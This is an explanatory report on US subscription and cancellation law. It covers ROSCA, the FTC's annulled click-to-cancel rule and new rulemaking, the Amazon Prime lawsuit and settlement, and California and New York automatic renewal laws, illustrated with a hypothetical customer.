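Congress also found that the membership clubs had exploited a common expectation that customers could accept or reject the membership when a free trial ended. ROSCA does not give them that chance, because a seller can obtain consent to the later charge at the start of the trial. Article 20 of the Digital Fairness Act would require the second decision that these customers expected.

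ROSCA's main strength is that it lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds from companies that violate it. The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act is weaker in this respect, because a 2021 Supreme Court ruling limited the agency's ability to obtain money for first violations. State attorneys general can also sue under ROSCA, but only for court orders to stop or correct the conduct. ROSCA applies only online, so it does not help a customer who signs a gym contract at the front desk and is later refused cancellation.

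### What the FTC's 2024 rule required

The FTC already had a 1973 rule on negative options, but it covered only arrangements like book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer refuses. By 2017 the FTC estimated that fewer than 100 sellers still fell under it. The agency began reviewing the rule in 2019 and issued guidance in 2021 that said cancelling should be at least as easy as signing up. The European Commission's guidance from that year gave much the same standard.

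The FTC received nearly 70 complaints a day about subscriptions and similar arrangements in 2024, up from 42 a day in 2021. Some of the increase may reflect the growing number of subscriptions. In October 2024 the agency's commissioners voted 3–2 to make the main points of the guidance binding.

The new rule covered every kind of negative option in any medium, including contracts signed on paper or agreed to by phone. The FTC estimated that 106,000 businesses used such offers. The rule also applied to trials with a small fee, which Article 20 of the Digital Fairness Act may not cover.

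Suppose that Marta lives in Ohio and that her language course costs the same in dollars. Under the FTC's rule, the sign-up page would have had to state four things right next to the button or box for her consent:

- that she would have to pay after the trial unless she acted
- the deadline for acting
- how much she would pay and how often
- how to find the cancellation page

She would also have had to agree to the automatic charge separately from the rest of the purchase. Ticking a box for this purpose alone would have been enough. The school would have had to keep proof of her consent for three years, unless its website made it technically impossible to complete the purchase without consenting.

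The click-to-cancel rule would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, and to offer it in the same medium. A company that enrolled customers online could not have made them talk to an employee or a chatbot to cancel unless they had done so to sign up. Customers who had joined by phone could have cancelled by calling a number that was answered or took messages during business hours. For customers who had joined in person, the company would also have had to offer cancellation online or by phone, so a gym could not have required them to visit.

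This wording settles one of the problems with the European principle that leaving should be as easy as joining. Cancelling had to be as easy for each customer as their own sign-up, even if other customers had to complete more steps. But the rule contained no method for measuring ease. Eight law professors worried that a company would design a complicated official sign-up process to justify a complicated exit, then let most customers skip the official sign-up. They suggested a separate ban on such tricks, but the FTC replied that the rule already prohibited them.

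The rule's most controversial provision banned sellers from misrepresenting any material fact about a product sold with a negative option, even if the fact had nothing to do with the subscription. A company that exaggerated the benefits of its vitamins could therefore face civil penalties under the rule if it sold them by subscription, but not if it sold them as a one-time purchase. Melissa Holyoak, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, called this a back-door way to obtain penalties in any industry that uses subscriptions. Her objection is fairly persuasive, since false health claims are harmful but are a different problem from subscription traps, even when the product is sold by subscription.

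Holyoak also feared that the risk of penalties would lead honest companies to abandon subscriptions that customers find convenient. This seems less likely, since the rule allowed automatic renewal, and a company that already let people cancel online would have had little to change.

### The reminder and the limit on retention offers

The FTC's 2023 proposal would have required an annual reminder for subscriptions without physical deliveries. The reminder would have named the service, stated the size and frequency of the charges, and explained how to cancel. The FTC reasoned that a monthly box of coffee reminds people that they are paying for it, while someone can easily forget a data security service that runs in the background.

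Only three of the 32 commenters on this part wanted to drop the reminder, and almost all the others wanted to change it, often in opposite directions. Consumer groups pointed out that a customer could make 12 monthly payments before the first reminder arrived. Cable and mobile companies wanted exemptions because their customers already received monthly bills. Some law professors suggested reminders for "zombie" subscriptions that a customer had not used for a long time, such as 24 months.

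The FTC left the reminder out of the final rule, saying it needed more information. It thought an annual message limited to non-physical goods might not be enough. The proposal also required companies to send the reminder in the medium the customer had used to sign up, so people who had joined by phone would have received a call they might well ignore. The proposal did not specify how long before a charge the reminder had to arrive, and the published accounts of the European draft do not specify this either.

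Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner who supported the rule, thought the reminder was good policy and mentioned people who had discovered that they or their parents were still paying for dial-up internet from the 1990s. The problem, in her view, was the limit on the FTC's powers. The agency can write rules only to prohibit or prevent unfair or deceptive practices, so it would have had to show that a company treats customers unfairly by staying silent about a contract they knowingly signed. Congress and state legislatures do not have to meet that test. Virginia, for instance, had just passed a law requiring notice 30 to 60 days before an annual renewal.

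The FTC also decided not to require a notice when a company changes the terms or raises the price. It said that customers who clearly agree to periodic increases may expect small ones, but that a huge increase within a short time would probably be unfair or deceptive. A rise from $60 to $96 that the sign-up page had clearly announced would therefore probably have been lawful, even if Marta had forgotten it a year later.

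The other major provision the FTC dropped concerned "saves", the discounts and arguments that companies present to customers who are trying to leave. The proposal would have required a company to ask first whether the customer wanted to hear them. Many commenters described long phone calls with salespeople who would not accept a refusal. But industry groups said that asking permission would add a step, and that the requirement could stop a company from warning a customer that she would lose her files. The FTC accepted that the provision might block such warnings and might also keep people from hearing about lower prices they would want. It planned to look for a better solution later.

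Companies would still have faced some limits on trying to persuade customers not to cancel. The FTC warned that a cancellation process would not count as simple if customers had to work through sales offers or wait an unreasonable time. As under the European draft, a company could probably have made a single offer that was easy to refuse. The FTC and companies would have had to argue over whether further offers were allowed.

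### Why the court annulled the rule

Business associations and companies challenged the rule in four federal appeals courts. A random draw sent the combined cases to the Eighth Circuit, which struck down the whole rule on 8 July 2025 because the FTC had not published a required analysis.

The FTC Act requires the FTC to issue a preliminary analysis of the costs and benefits of any rule it proposes and of any reasonable alternatives. The public can then comment on the analysis. An amendment to an existing rule is exempt if the FTC estimates that it will affect the economy by less than $100 million a year. In 2023 the FTC estimated that its amendments would stay below this threshold, because most sellers already had some form of disclosure, consent and cancellation process. It therefore issued no preliminary analysis.

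Industry groups disputed the estimate at a hearing in early 2024 before an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence for a government agency. According to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the judge calculated that the total cost to 106,000 businesses would pass $100 million if each spent about $940. That amount would buy 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates in evidence, and the judge thought it unrealistic to expect businesses to need less. A trade association estimated that each major cable operator would spend between $12 million and $25 million.

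The judge also noted that the rule would be cheap, as the FTC claimed, if almost every business already complied, but the FTC had justified the rule by describing widespread abuses.

After this April 2024 finding, the FTC published the final rule with a final analysis but never issued the preliminary one. In court it argued that its duty to issue a preliminary analysis depended on its original estimate, and that nothing in the Act required it to produce one a year later. It also argued that any mistake was harmless because businesses had commented on the proposal and submitted expert reports at the hearing, and because even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs.

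The Eighth Circuit rejected both arguments. Under the Act, the FTC "shall issue" a preliminary analysis, and the final analysis must respond to public comments on it. Without the preliminary analysis, nobody could make those comments. The FTC could have reissued its proposal with the analysis after the hearing, as agencies sometimes do. The court also worried that an agency could avoid scrutiny in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate, although it did not accuse the FTC of bad faith.

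The court found that businesses were harmed because they had lost a chance to argue for less burdensome alternatives. The hearing had dealt with the costs of the rule, and the final analysis discussed only two alternatives, both briefly. Better arguments might have changed the outcome, since the FTC had adopted the rule by a 3–2 vote with a long dissent.

The court's reading of the Act is convincing, but its finding of harm is more debatable. The FTC had received over 16,000 comments, including many from the industries that sued, and three commissioners had heard most of the objections before they voted. Holyoak fairly criticised the FTC for basing part of its upper estimate of the benefits on complaints from 25 gym customers, but the sevenfold comparison used the lower estimate. Still, the legal test for harm is easy for challengers to meet in such cases, and a proper discussion of alternatives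 might have made a difference. A narrower rule on misrepresentation, for example, might have won another vote.

The FTC asked the court to annul the rule only for the parties that had sued. The court considered this unworkable for such a broad rule. It also declined to keep the less controversial parts, despite a clause meant to preserve them, because the missing analysis affected the whole rule.

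The court did not decide whether the FTC has the power to adopt such a rule. It also left open the challengers' arguments that the rule did not define unfair practices specifically enough, that the FTC had not shown such practices to be prevalent across the economy, and that one standard for all subscriptions was unreasonable. But it remarked that the FTC had tried to bring the general standards of section 5 into a more restricted rulemaking process. This suggests that another equally broad rule could lose in court even if the FTC followed the required procedure.

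### The new rulemaking

The annulment brought back the 1973 rule, as McDowell, VanDruff and colleagues (2026) explain in *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. On 11 March 2026 the FTC announced a new attempt to update it. In its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*, the FTC asks for comments on how to help consumers avoid unintended recurring payments and cancel "without unwarranted obstacles".

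This document is an advance notice, the earliest formal stage of rulemaking, and contains no draft rule. In it, the FTC asks whether a new rule is necessary or whether consumer education, guidance for businesses and enforcement of existing laws would be enough, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), a legal blog post. The FTC also asks whether to revive parts of the annulled rule, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *FTC Seeks Comment on Updates to Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026).

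The public had until 13 April 2026 to comment. The FTC can then propose a full rule, make specific amendments or take no further action, according to the law firm Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). If it proposes a rule with a large economic effect, it must publish the preliminary analysis it left out last time. In *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), ZwillGen, another law firm, expects the process to take years. The previous attempt took about five years from the advance notice to the final rule. At that pace, a new rule would arrive in spring 2031.

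The FTC's leadership has changed since 2024, but it does not seem opposed to regulating subscriptions. Covington describes the issue as a major priority for the agency under President Trump. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has stressed that negative options can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). Customers can have these benefits and still be able to cancel easily.

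A narrower rule on cancellation may have the best chance of success. Even Holyoak, in dissent, named cancellation requirements as a gap the FTC could lawfully fill. Such a rule would omit the broad ban on misrepresentation, which the FTC can already pursue under other laws, and would be easier to support with evidence from complaints.

### What happens when a free trial ends

For now, online sellers have to follow ROSCA, section 5 of the FTC Act and state law, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Click to Cancel Rule Days Before Compliance Deadline* (2025). The lawyer John Di Giacomo gives a similar account in *Click-to-Cancel Rule and the Restore Online Shoppers Act*, a guide updated in October 2026. He writes that the court annulled the 2024 changes before they took effect. That is true of the duties on disclosure, consent and cancellation, but the ban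 on misrepresentation had applied since 14 January 2025.

The table compares what federal law demands from Marta's language school now with what the annulled rule would have added.

| Step | ROSCA, in force | 2024 rule, annulled |
|---|---|---|
| Marta enters her card number | Clear disclosure of all material terms first | The same, with the main terms next to the request for consent |
| She agrees to the later charge | Express informed consent before the charge | Consent separate from the rest of the purchase |
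| The trial ends | No reminder or second consent | No reminder or second consent |
| The contract renews | No reminder | No reminder |
| She wants to cancel | "Simple mechanisms" | At least as easy as signing up, in the same medium |

If Marta reads the terms on 1 September and agrees to pay $60 after the trial, the school can charge her on 1 October without asking again. ROSCA requires consent before the charge, and she gave it a month earlier. Current EU law gives the same result. In its 2023 proposal, the FTC raised an additional consent for free trials as a possible alternative, but the final rule did not include it, so Marta would have owed the money even if the rule had survived.

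The outcome changes if the sign-up page was unclear. If the price appeared only in small grey text below the sign-up button, for example, the school could not easily claim that she had given express informed consent. But ROSCA does not let customers sue, so a refund under federal law depends on the FTC taking up the case. The FTC is unlikely to do so over one person's $60, but it would be more likely to pursue a school that had charged 400,000 people.

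Federal law is stricter about some trials that people accept by phone. If a telemarketer already has a customer's account details and offers a trial that turns into a paid contract, the Telemarketing Sales Rule requires the telemarketer to get at least the last four digits of the account number from the customer and to record the entire call. This makes it harder to charge someone who thought she was only accepting a gift. The rule does not require the telemarketer to contact the customer again when the trial ends.

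State and city rules can go further than federal law. California has its own automatic renewal law, and New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. Elsewhere, a customer trying to cancel a trial may still have to argue about whether a long series of screens is a "simple" way to cancel. The FTC raised that question in its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon over Prime.

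## The case against Amazon over Prime

The FTC sued Amazon on 21 June 2023 over Prime, which then cost American customers $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The click-to-cancel rule did not exist yet, so the agency relied on the three duties in ROSCA and the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Amazon called the claims "false on the facts and the law", according to FBC News' *Amazon duped millions of consumers into enrolling in Prime* (2023). The two sides settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, before a jury decided whether cancelling Prime had been "simple".

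### How shoppers joined

According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), an Amazon shopper in February 2020 who had entered an address and card number could be shown a page about Prime that they couldn't skip before placing the order. Pressing a large orange button marked "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" enrolled them in Prime. To buy without joining, they had to find a less conspicuous link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

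Marta would become a member even if she then decided not to buy the kettle. Amazon would charge the card she had already given, either immediately or after a free trial. The final checkout page offered Prime again, calling it "FREE" four times and promising "no commitments". These details come from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), which set out both sides' evidence shortly before the trial.

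The FTC alleged that Amazon knowingly signed up millions of people without their consent. One internal document said that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another called the problem "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that executives rejected or reversed clearer designs because those designs reduced the number of new members.

Amazon's employees testified that only a few customers had joined by accident. The company also offered expert evidence that shoppers who see a "No thanks" link beside an orange trial button probably understand what the button does. The internal documents make it hard to believe that Amazon was unaware of the problem, but they are weaker evidence of its size. The percentages from Amazon's own surveys are redacted in the public version of the complaint.

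### The "Iliad" cancellation path

Amazon's name for its online cancellation process was "Iliad", which the FTC linked to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war. A member started by pressing "End Membership", but this did not end anything. She then had to confirm her decision on three pages:

- a marketing page, where she pressed "Cancel My Benefits"
- a page of alternatives, including other payment plans and a student membership, where she pressed "Continue to Cancel"
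- a final page, where she pressed a button showing the date on which her membership would end

Even a customer who made no mistakes needed at least four clicks to cancel Prime. The FTC alleged that the main purpose of the cancellation process was to thwart people who wanted to leave. An internal Amazon document described the goal as keeping more of the members who tried to cancel.

Many people who entered Iliad but did not finish cancelling used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. The FTC also had evidence that these people had not pressed a button to keep their membership. Some may have changed their minds, but it seems more likely that many gave up or thought they had already cancelled, because a customer who had just decided to keep Prime would probably have used it within three months.

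Amazon presented evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other digital subscriptions used similar ones. The second point is weak because a common process can still obstruct cancellation. Members could also cancel by phone, online chat, email or a help page, but the FTC showed that they rarely used these methods.

### What the court decided before the trial

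On 17 September 2025 the court ruled on the questions that it thought did not need a jury.

| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Does ROSCA cover Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon take card details before disclosing all the main terms? | Yes, which violated ROSCA |
| Did it disclose the terms clearly? | Left to the jury |
| Did customers give express informed consent? | Left to the jury |
| Was there a simple way to cancel? | Left to the jury |
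| Did Amazon know enough about its violations to owe a civil penalty? | Left to the jury |

Amazon argued that ROSCA did not apply because customers accept Prime once, by pressing a button, and that agreement covers later payments. The court answered that members can cancel at any time, so each new payment resembles a separate contract that the customer accepts by staying silent. If Amazon had won this point, ROSCA would have covered few ordinary subscriptions.

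The court found that Amazon violated ROSCA by collecting the card number on one page and disclosing Prime's terms on the next, because the law requires the disclosure first. Amazon argued that it obtained consent to use the card for Prime when it showed the terms. The court held that a company may offer customers the choice to reuse a stored card, but only after disclosing the terms.

People usually notice that they are buying something when a website asks them to pay. Marta had already given Amazon her card details for the kettle, so no second request for payment warned her that she was also buying a subscription. A customer who reads the terms is no worse off without that request.

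The two sides also disagreed about what "simple" meant. The FTC defined it as "easy", and Amazon as "readily understood or performed". The court adopted Amazon's definition but could not decide whether Iliad met it, because each side had evidence that a reasonable jury could accept.

Amazon argued that ROSCA was unconstitutionally vague, leaving Amazon to guess what the law required. The court rejected this, partly because Amazon had earlier called ROSCA a "clear statute". A law regulating business can leave some uncertainty as long as it sets a standard.

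The FTC had also sued three executives. The court held that Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, who had run Prime, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon during their time in charge. It left Russell Grandinetti's liability to the jury.

### The settlement

The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and to put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. The FTC said the penalty was its largest ever for a rule violation and only the third it had obtained in a ROSCA case. The total is a tenth of the $25 billion that, according to the complaint, Amazon earned from Prime fees each year.

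Under the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing but must comply for three years, and Amazon must comply for ten.

The defendants neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, except where the order says otherwise. AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* reports that Amazon said afterwards that it and its executives had "always followed the law". That statement is hard to reconcile with the court's ruling on card details, which the settlement repeats and which Amazon gave up its right to appeal. But no court found that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent or that Iliad was unlawful.

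The order is fairly specific about the sign-up screens. Amazon must:

- give customers a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping"
- mention Prime on the button that starts the membership, for example "Join Prime"
- state the price on the sign-up page and say that the membership renews

These changes would have helped Marta with the kettle, because "Join Prime" tells her what the button does.

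The cancellation terms are much vaguer. The process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The order sets no maximum number of pages or clicks and does not ban offers to customers who are leaving. It also does not require a reminder before a trial ends, so someone who knowingly starts a trial and forgets about it is no better protected than before.

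Amazon must also keep a copy of every sign-up and cancellation screen it uses during the first five years, which should make a future dispute easier to resolve.

### Refunds so far

The FTC estimated that unwanted sign-ups and obstructed cancellations had affected 35 million people. Amazon could not easily tell which members had joined by accident, so the order used their level of Prime use as a rough test. The order covered people who, between 23 June 2019 and 23 June 2025, had joined through one of the disputed screens or had tried and failed to cancel online.

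People who had joined through those screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period received automatic refunds of up to $51. Others who had used no more than ten benefits could file a claim saying they had joined unintentionally or failed to cancel.

The test probably works well for people who never noticed their membership. It is less fair to a frequent shopper who joined by accident, since Amazon may have counted every fast delivery as a benefit, even if she would have been happy to wait. Some people who joined deliberately and then rarely used Prime also get paid under the test.

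The FTC said the fund would provide "full relief", but $51 is just over a third of the $139 annual fee. It would cover three monthly payments, so people who noticed the charge quickly recovered a much larger share of their money than those who missed it for a year.

Amazon had issued over $845 million in refunds by September 2026, according to the FTC. Each refund was no more than $51, so at least 16.5 million people received one. Under the original order, Amazon had to keep extending refunds to more groups of customers until it had paid out $1 billion, but could then take back whatever remained in the fund.

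A revised order in September 2026 extended automatic refunds to people who had used up to 20 benefits a year, so they no longer have to file a claim. Someone who overlooked a subscription for years may well overlook a claims form too, but the change also means that more of the money will go to people who wanted Prime.

The revised order also raised the maximum refund to $200. But the extra $149 is not guaranteed, according to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*. Customers can receive it only if they have already accepted a refund and the total accepted by all customers is below a set threshold by February 2027. They are therefore more likely to get the extra money if other people don't collect their refunds. Amazon is due to finish the payments by April 2027.

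### Two clicks in Europe

By then, European consumer authorities had already got Amazon, without going to court, to make Prime easier to cancel by shortening the process. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the misleading label "Cancel My Benefits" to "Continue to Cancel". It introduced the two-click process in the EU in July 2022. American customers did not get the "Continue to Cancel" label until October 2022.

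| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Negotiation | Investigation, lawsuit and settlement |
| Authorities raised the issue | By 2021 | By 2021 |
| Shorter cancellation process | July 2022, two clicks | March 2023, two pages |
| Final agreement | 2022 | September 2025 |
| Sign-up screens | No change reported | Clearer buttons and price information |
| Payments by Amazon | None reported | $2.5 billion |

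European authorities got Amazon to adopt a better cancellation process than the one it introduced for American customers eight months later. Amazon shortened the American process under pressure from regulators, three months before the FTC sued.

The lawsuit did more than a two-click exit for people who had already lost money. Easier cancellation does not repay a customer who unknowingly paid for Prime for two years, and it does not stop other shoppers from joining by accident. The prospect of a large penalty may also deter other companies, because a company that is only asked to stop obstructing customers can keep what it earned in the meantime.

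### Enforcing a short law without a detailed rule

The case gives some support to the view that existing law is enough. ROSCA survived a constitutional challenge from one of the world's largest companies and led to a $2.5 billion settlement. But the FTC had unusually frank internal documents and a defendant that could afford to pay. A smaller company might leave less evidence of its intentions, and an agency with limited staff might not think the case worth several years of work.

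The FTC alleged that Amazon's sign-up screens had violated ROSCA since 2014 and that its cancellation process had done so since 2016. After more than two years of litigation, nobody had decided whether three pages of confirmations were "simple". The court could rule without a jury on when Amazon collected card details, because ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the terms first and the judge only had to check the order of the pages.

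A more detailed cancellation rule would also have made the other part of the case easier. Under the FTC's annulled rule, the agency could have compared the single button that made Marta a member with the four clicks she needed to leave. Under the German rule, the cancellation button must lead directly to a confirmation page, so Iliad's first two pages would have been unlawful regardless of Amazon's survey results about them.

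The settlement binds only Amazon and the executives who signed it, so other companies can infer as little from it as from the European agreement. If the FTC adopts a new subscription rule before the order expires in 2035, that rule will replace the order's sign-up and cancellation requirements, even if the new rule is less strict.

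## California's automatic renewal law

Companies that sell subscriptions in California already have to follow a rule about as detailed as the FTC rule that a court struck down. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2863* (2024) tightened the state's automatic renewal law for contracts that people enter into, amend or extend on or after 1 July 2025. Because this includes extended contracts, the new rules probably apply to an older subscription the next time it renews.

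California did not adopt the main idea of Article 20 of the European draft, which is that a free trial should become a paid contract only if the customer makes a second decision. In California, the customer's agreement at the start is enough. But the law sets the number of days for most notices and limits the obstacles a company may put in the way of cancelling.

### Signing up

Suppose Marta lives in Los Angeles and her language school gives her two free months instead of 30 days. Her trial runs from 1 September to 31 October 2026. The school charges her $60 on 1 November and $96 a year later.

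Before she agrees, the school must show her the renewal terms beside the request for her consent. These include the cancellation policy, the length of each term, the recurring charge and, if the school already knows it, the amount the charge will rise to, so the $96 must be on the sign-up page. The terms must also stand out from the surrounding text, for instance in larger type or a contrasting colour.

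The school then needs Marta's "express affirmative consent" to these terms. An earlier version of the bill required consent separate from the other terms of the contract, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automatic renewal and continuous service offers* (2024). Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2863* (2024) show. As written, the law therefore requires less than the FTC's annulled rule, and a company could argue that one button can cover both the purchase and the renewal.

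Local prosecutors interpret the consent requirement more strictly. Their settlements require customers to accept the renewal terms through a checkbox, signature or consent button, and the prosecutors have long maintained that the law itself requires this, according to the law firm Benesch. Courts could disagree, but most companies would probably rather add a checkbox than litigate the question.

The school must keep proof of Marta's consent for three years or until one year after the contract ends, whichever is longer. If she leaves at the end of October 2028, it must keep the proof until the end of October 2029. It must also send her a confirmation she can save, which gives the terms and explains how to cancel before she pays.

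California also bans companies from misrepresenting any material fact about the product itself, not just about the subscription. Holyoak objected to a similar ban in the FTC's rule, although a state legislature has wider powers than the FTC.

### The notice windows

The table applies the law's notice periods to Marta's contract. The first row counts back from the last free day and the next two from the day of the charge.

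| What is about to happen | When the school must write | Marta's dates |
|---|---|---|
| A free trial or discounted price that lasted more than 31 days ends | 3 to 21 days before | 10 to 28 October 2026 |
| A contract with a first term of a year or more renews | 15 to 45 days before | 17 September to 17 October 2027 |
| The price changes | 7 to 30 days before | 2 to 25 October 2027 |
| Nothing in particular (yearly reminder) | Once a year | No fixed date |

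The trial and renewal notices must state that the contract will renew unless Marta cancels, how long the next term lasts, what it costs and how to cancel. An electronic notice must include a link to the cancellation process or an equivalent. The school must send the price notice even if she agreed to the increase when she signed up, so it cannot rely on her remembering the $96 from a page she saw 14 months earlier. A single message sent between 2 and 17 October 2027 would fall within both windows, and the law does not seem to forbid combining the two notices.

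The first row of the table may not apply to Marta. If an offer would otherwise require both a trial notice and an annual renewal notice, the business has to send only the renewal notice. One notice is enough for a discounted first year, because the discount and the term end on the same day. But Marta's trial ends a year before her first renewal. Read literally, the law lets the school skip the October 2026 notice, charge her $60 in November, and wait until autumn 2027 to send her a renewal notice.

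A court might avoid this result by applying the exception only when the two notices would concern the same date. Marta could also argue that going from nothing to $60 is a change in price, which would require a notice between 2 and 25 October 2026. But that argument would apply to every free trial and leave the separate trial notice with little purpose. A careful school would send a message between 10 and 25 October 2026, which would satisfy either reading.

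Customers with trials of 31 days or less cannot make this argument about the exception, because the law does not require a trial notice for them. Marta had 30 free days in the original example, so California law would not have required the company to send her one. A company can avoid this duty by shortening its trial from five weeks to four.

The yearly reminder must name the service, state the size and frequency of the charges, and explain how to cancel. The law requires it for an "annual automatic renewal agreement or continuous service agreement". Cooley's *California Automatic Renewal Law Amendments Take Effect on July 1, 2025* (2025) describes it as a reminder for all subscriptions, which seems right for the usual monthly plan that runs until the customer cancels. Customers get far fewer messages than they would with a notice before every monthly renewal, but a forgetful customer could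 pay for a year before the first reminder.

### Cancelling, and one more offer

In California, a customer who subscribed online must be able to cancel entirely online, at will, without steps that obstruct or delay her. The company can provide a prominent link or button in her account or device settings, or a pre-written email for her to send. If she has an account, the company may ask her to log in first, which the Cologne court did not allow in Germany. If she has forgotten her password, the company must offer another way to cancel, such as a phone number. It must answer calls promptly during business hours, and if she leaves a voicemail, it must cancel the contract or call her back within one business day.

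If Marta exercises her right to cancel "at will" on 20 November 2027, she prevents the 2028 renewal, but the cancellation provisions do not entitle her to a refund for the unused months.

California allows retention offers under conditions that the FTC never managed to settle. On a website, the school may show Marta a discount or explain what she will lose, but only if a prominent "click to cancel" button stays next to the offer. Once she presses it, the school must promptly process the cancellation. On the phone, the employee must first tell her that she can finish cancelling at any time by saying so.

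Lawyers generally take this to mean one save attempt. Venable's *July 1 and July 14 Autorenewal and Negative Option Compliance Deadlines* (2025) describes "one single discount or benefit", and the law firm Davis+Gilbert also reads the online rule as permitting one attempt. The law doesn't give a number and refers only to "a discounted offer, retention benefit, or information". A company could perhaps put two discounts on the same screen, but it could hardly show another after the customer presses the button, because it must then process her request.

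Amazon's Iliad process would probably have broken this rule, because the button on its marketing page led to a page of alternative plans, which looks like a second attempt to keep the customer. The rule would still let a company warn customers that they were about to lose their files.

### Who can sue

The state's Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys can all enforce the law (Mon and Chun, 2025, *California AG Issues Alert on California’s Automatic Renewal Law*). Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, according to Orrick's *Navigating Federal and California Negative Option Rules* (2025). Goods or services that a company supplied in breach of the law may also count as gifts, and the customer can then get a full refund.

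Marta cannot sue under the renewal law, because the California Court of Appeal held in *Mayron v. Google LLC* (2020) that it gives customers no right of action. The court also held that the plaintiff could not sue under the state's unfair competition law, because he had not alleged an injury caused by Google's conduct. Customers who were harmed can sue under that law and two other consumer statutes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Complying with State Auto Renewal Laws*. If the school sent no renewal notice, Marta would need to argue that she would have cancelled had she received one. That is plausible if she hadn't opened the app for ten months, but much less so if she took a lesson the week before the renewal. Because only $96 is at stake, private enforcement depends largely on class actions.

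On 18 August 2025, a judge in Santa Clara County ordered the meal kit company HelloFresh to pay $7.5 million under a settlement. Prosecutors alleged that the company had failed to disclose its terms clearly before taking payment details, obtain consent, send a proper confirmation or offer an easy way to cancel (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, *HelloFresh to Pay $7.5 Million for Deceptive Subscription Practices*, 2025). HelloFresh did not admit liability.

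Only $1 million of this was for customers. Another $6.38 million was civil penalties, which the prosecuting agencies shared, and $120,000 covered the cost of the investigation. Customers got about 13% of the total, compared with 60% in the Amazon settlement. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the penalty equals 2,552 violations. That seems low if each wrongly enrolled customer counts as one, since HelloFresh has about three quarters of the American meal kit market. But a settlement also reflects the chance that prosecutors would have lost.

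Letting agencies keep the penalties can help fund further cases. The prosecutors belong to a task force that the Los Angeles office set up in 2015 to handle subscription complaints, and few consumer authorities have a group dedicated to that work. But keeping the penalties could also tempt prosecutors to favor them over refunds, and the HelloFresh figures offer little reassurance about that.

### New York's version

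Mon and Chun (2025) report in *NY Quietly Amends Automatic Renewal Law* that New York amended its own law in a budget bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 9 May 2025, and that the changes apply from that November. Many of the law's duties resemble California's. It sets the same notice periods, 3 to 21 days for longer trials and 15 to 45 days for annual contracts, but counts them back from the cancellation deadline, so the notice has to arrive while the customer can still cancel.

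The New York State Senate's *Section 527-A Unlawful practices* (2025) also lacks the exception that may leave Marta without a trial notice. In New York, the school would have to write to her before the trial ended and again before the annual renewal.

New York's most distinctive rule concerns price rises. A company must either get the customer's consent before charging a higher price or give her at least 14 days after the charge to cancel, with a refund for the remaining term. If the school had announced $96 but charges Marta $120 on 1 November 2027 without asking her, she can cancel after 10 days and get back about $117. She probably has no such right if it charges the $96, because she accepted that price when she signed up. The rule gives some customers a chance to react after they are charged, which the Court of Justice refused to Sofatutor's customers.

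New York is more lenient in other respects. A company may make retention offers without showing a cancel button beside them, as long as it does not obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. Penalties are normally at most $100 for a single violation, or $500 for a knowing one, and a company can avoid liability if it proves that it made an honest mistake despite taking reasonable precautions.

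New York City's rule copies most of the state law but adds stronger remedies. Fines start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations, and a company must refund anything it charged after the customer first tried to cancel. People who signed up in person must also be able to cancel online, whereas state law lets the company offer a phone number instead.

### Fifty possible rulebooks

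About 30 states now have some law on automatic renewal or online cancellation, according to Skadden's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). Businesses object to having to track them all. When New York City proposed its rule, groups representing streaming, telecoms, gyms and newspapers argued that state law was enough and that a local version could cause confusion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied in *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) that the rule matches state law except on penalties, refunds and the ways customers can cancel.

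A company can avoid much of the problem by following the strictest law everywhere. For example, Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Amends Automatic Renewal Law... Again* expected an earlier New York amendment on annual notices to add little work for companies that already complied with California's law. But California's law is not the strictest on every point. Louisiana's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a notice at least three days before any trial converts, according to Kelley Drye's *Summer 2026 Autorenewal Roundup* (2026), so a company with a 14-day trial would have to send that notice in Louisiana but not in California. Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026) also advises companies that comply with California's law to recheck their notice dates for New York City.

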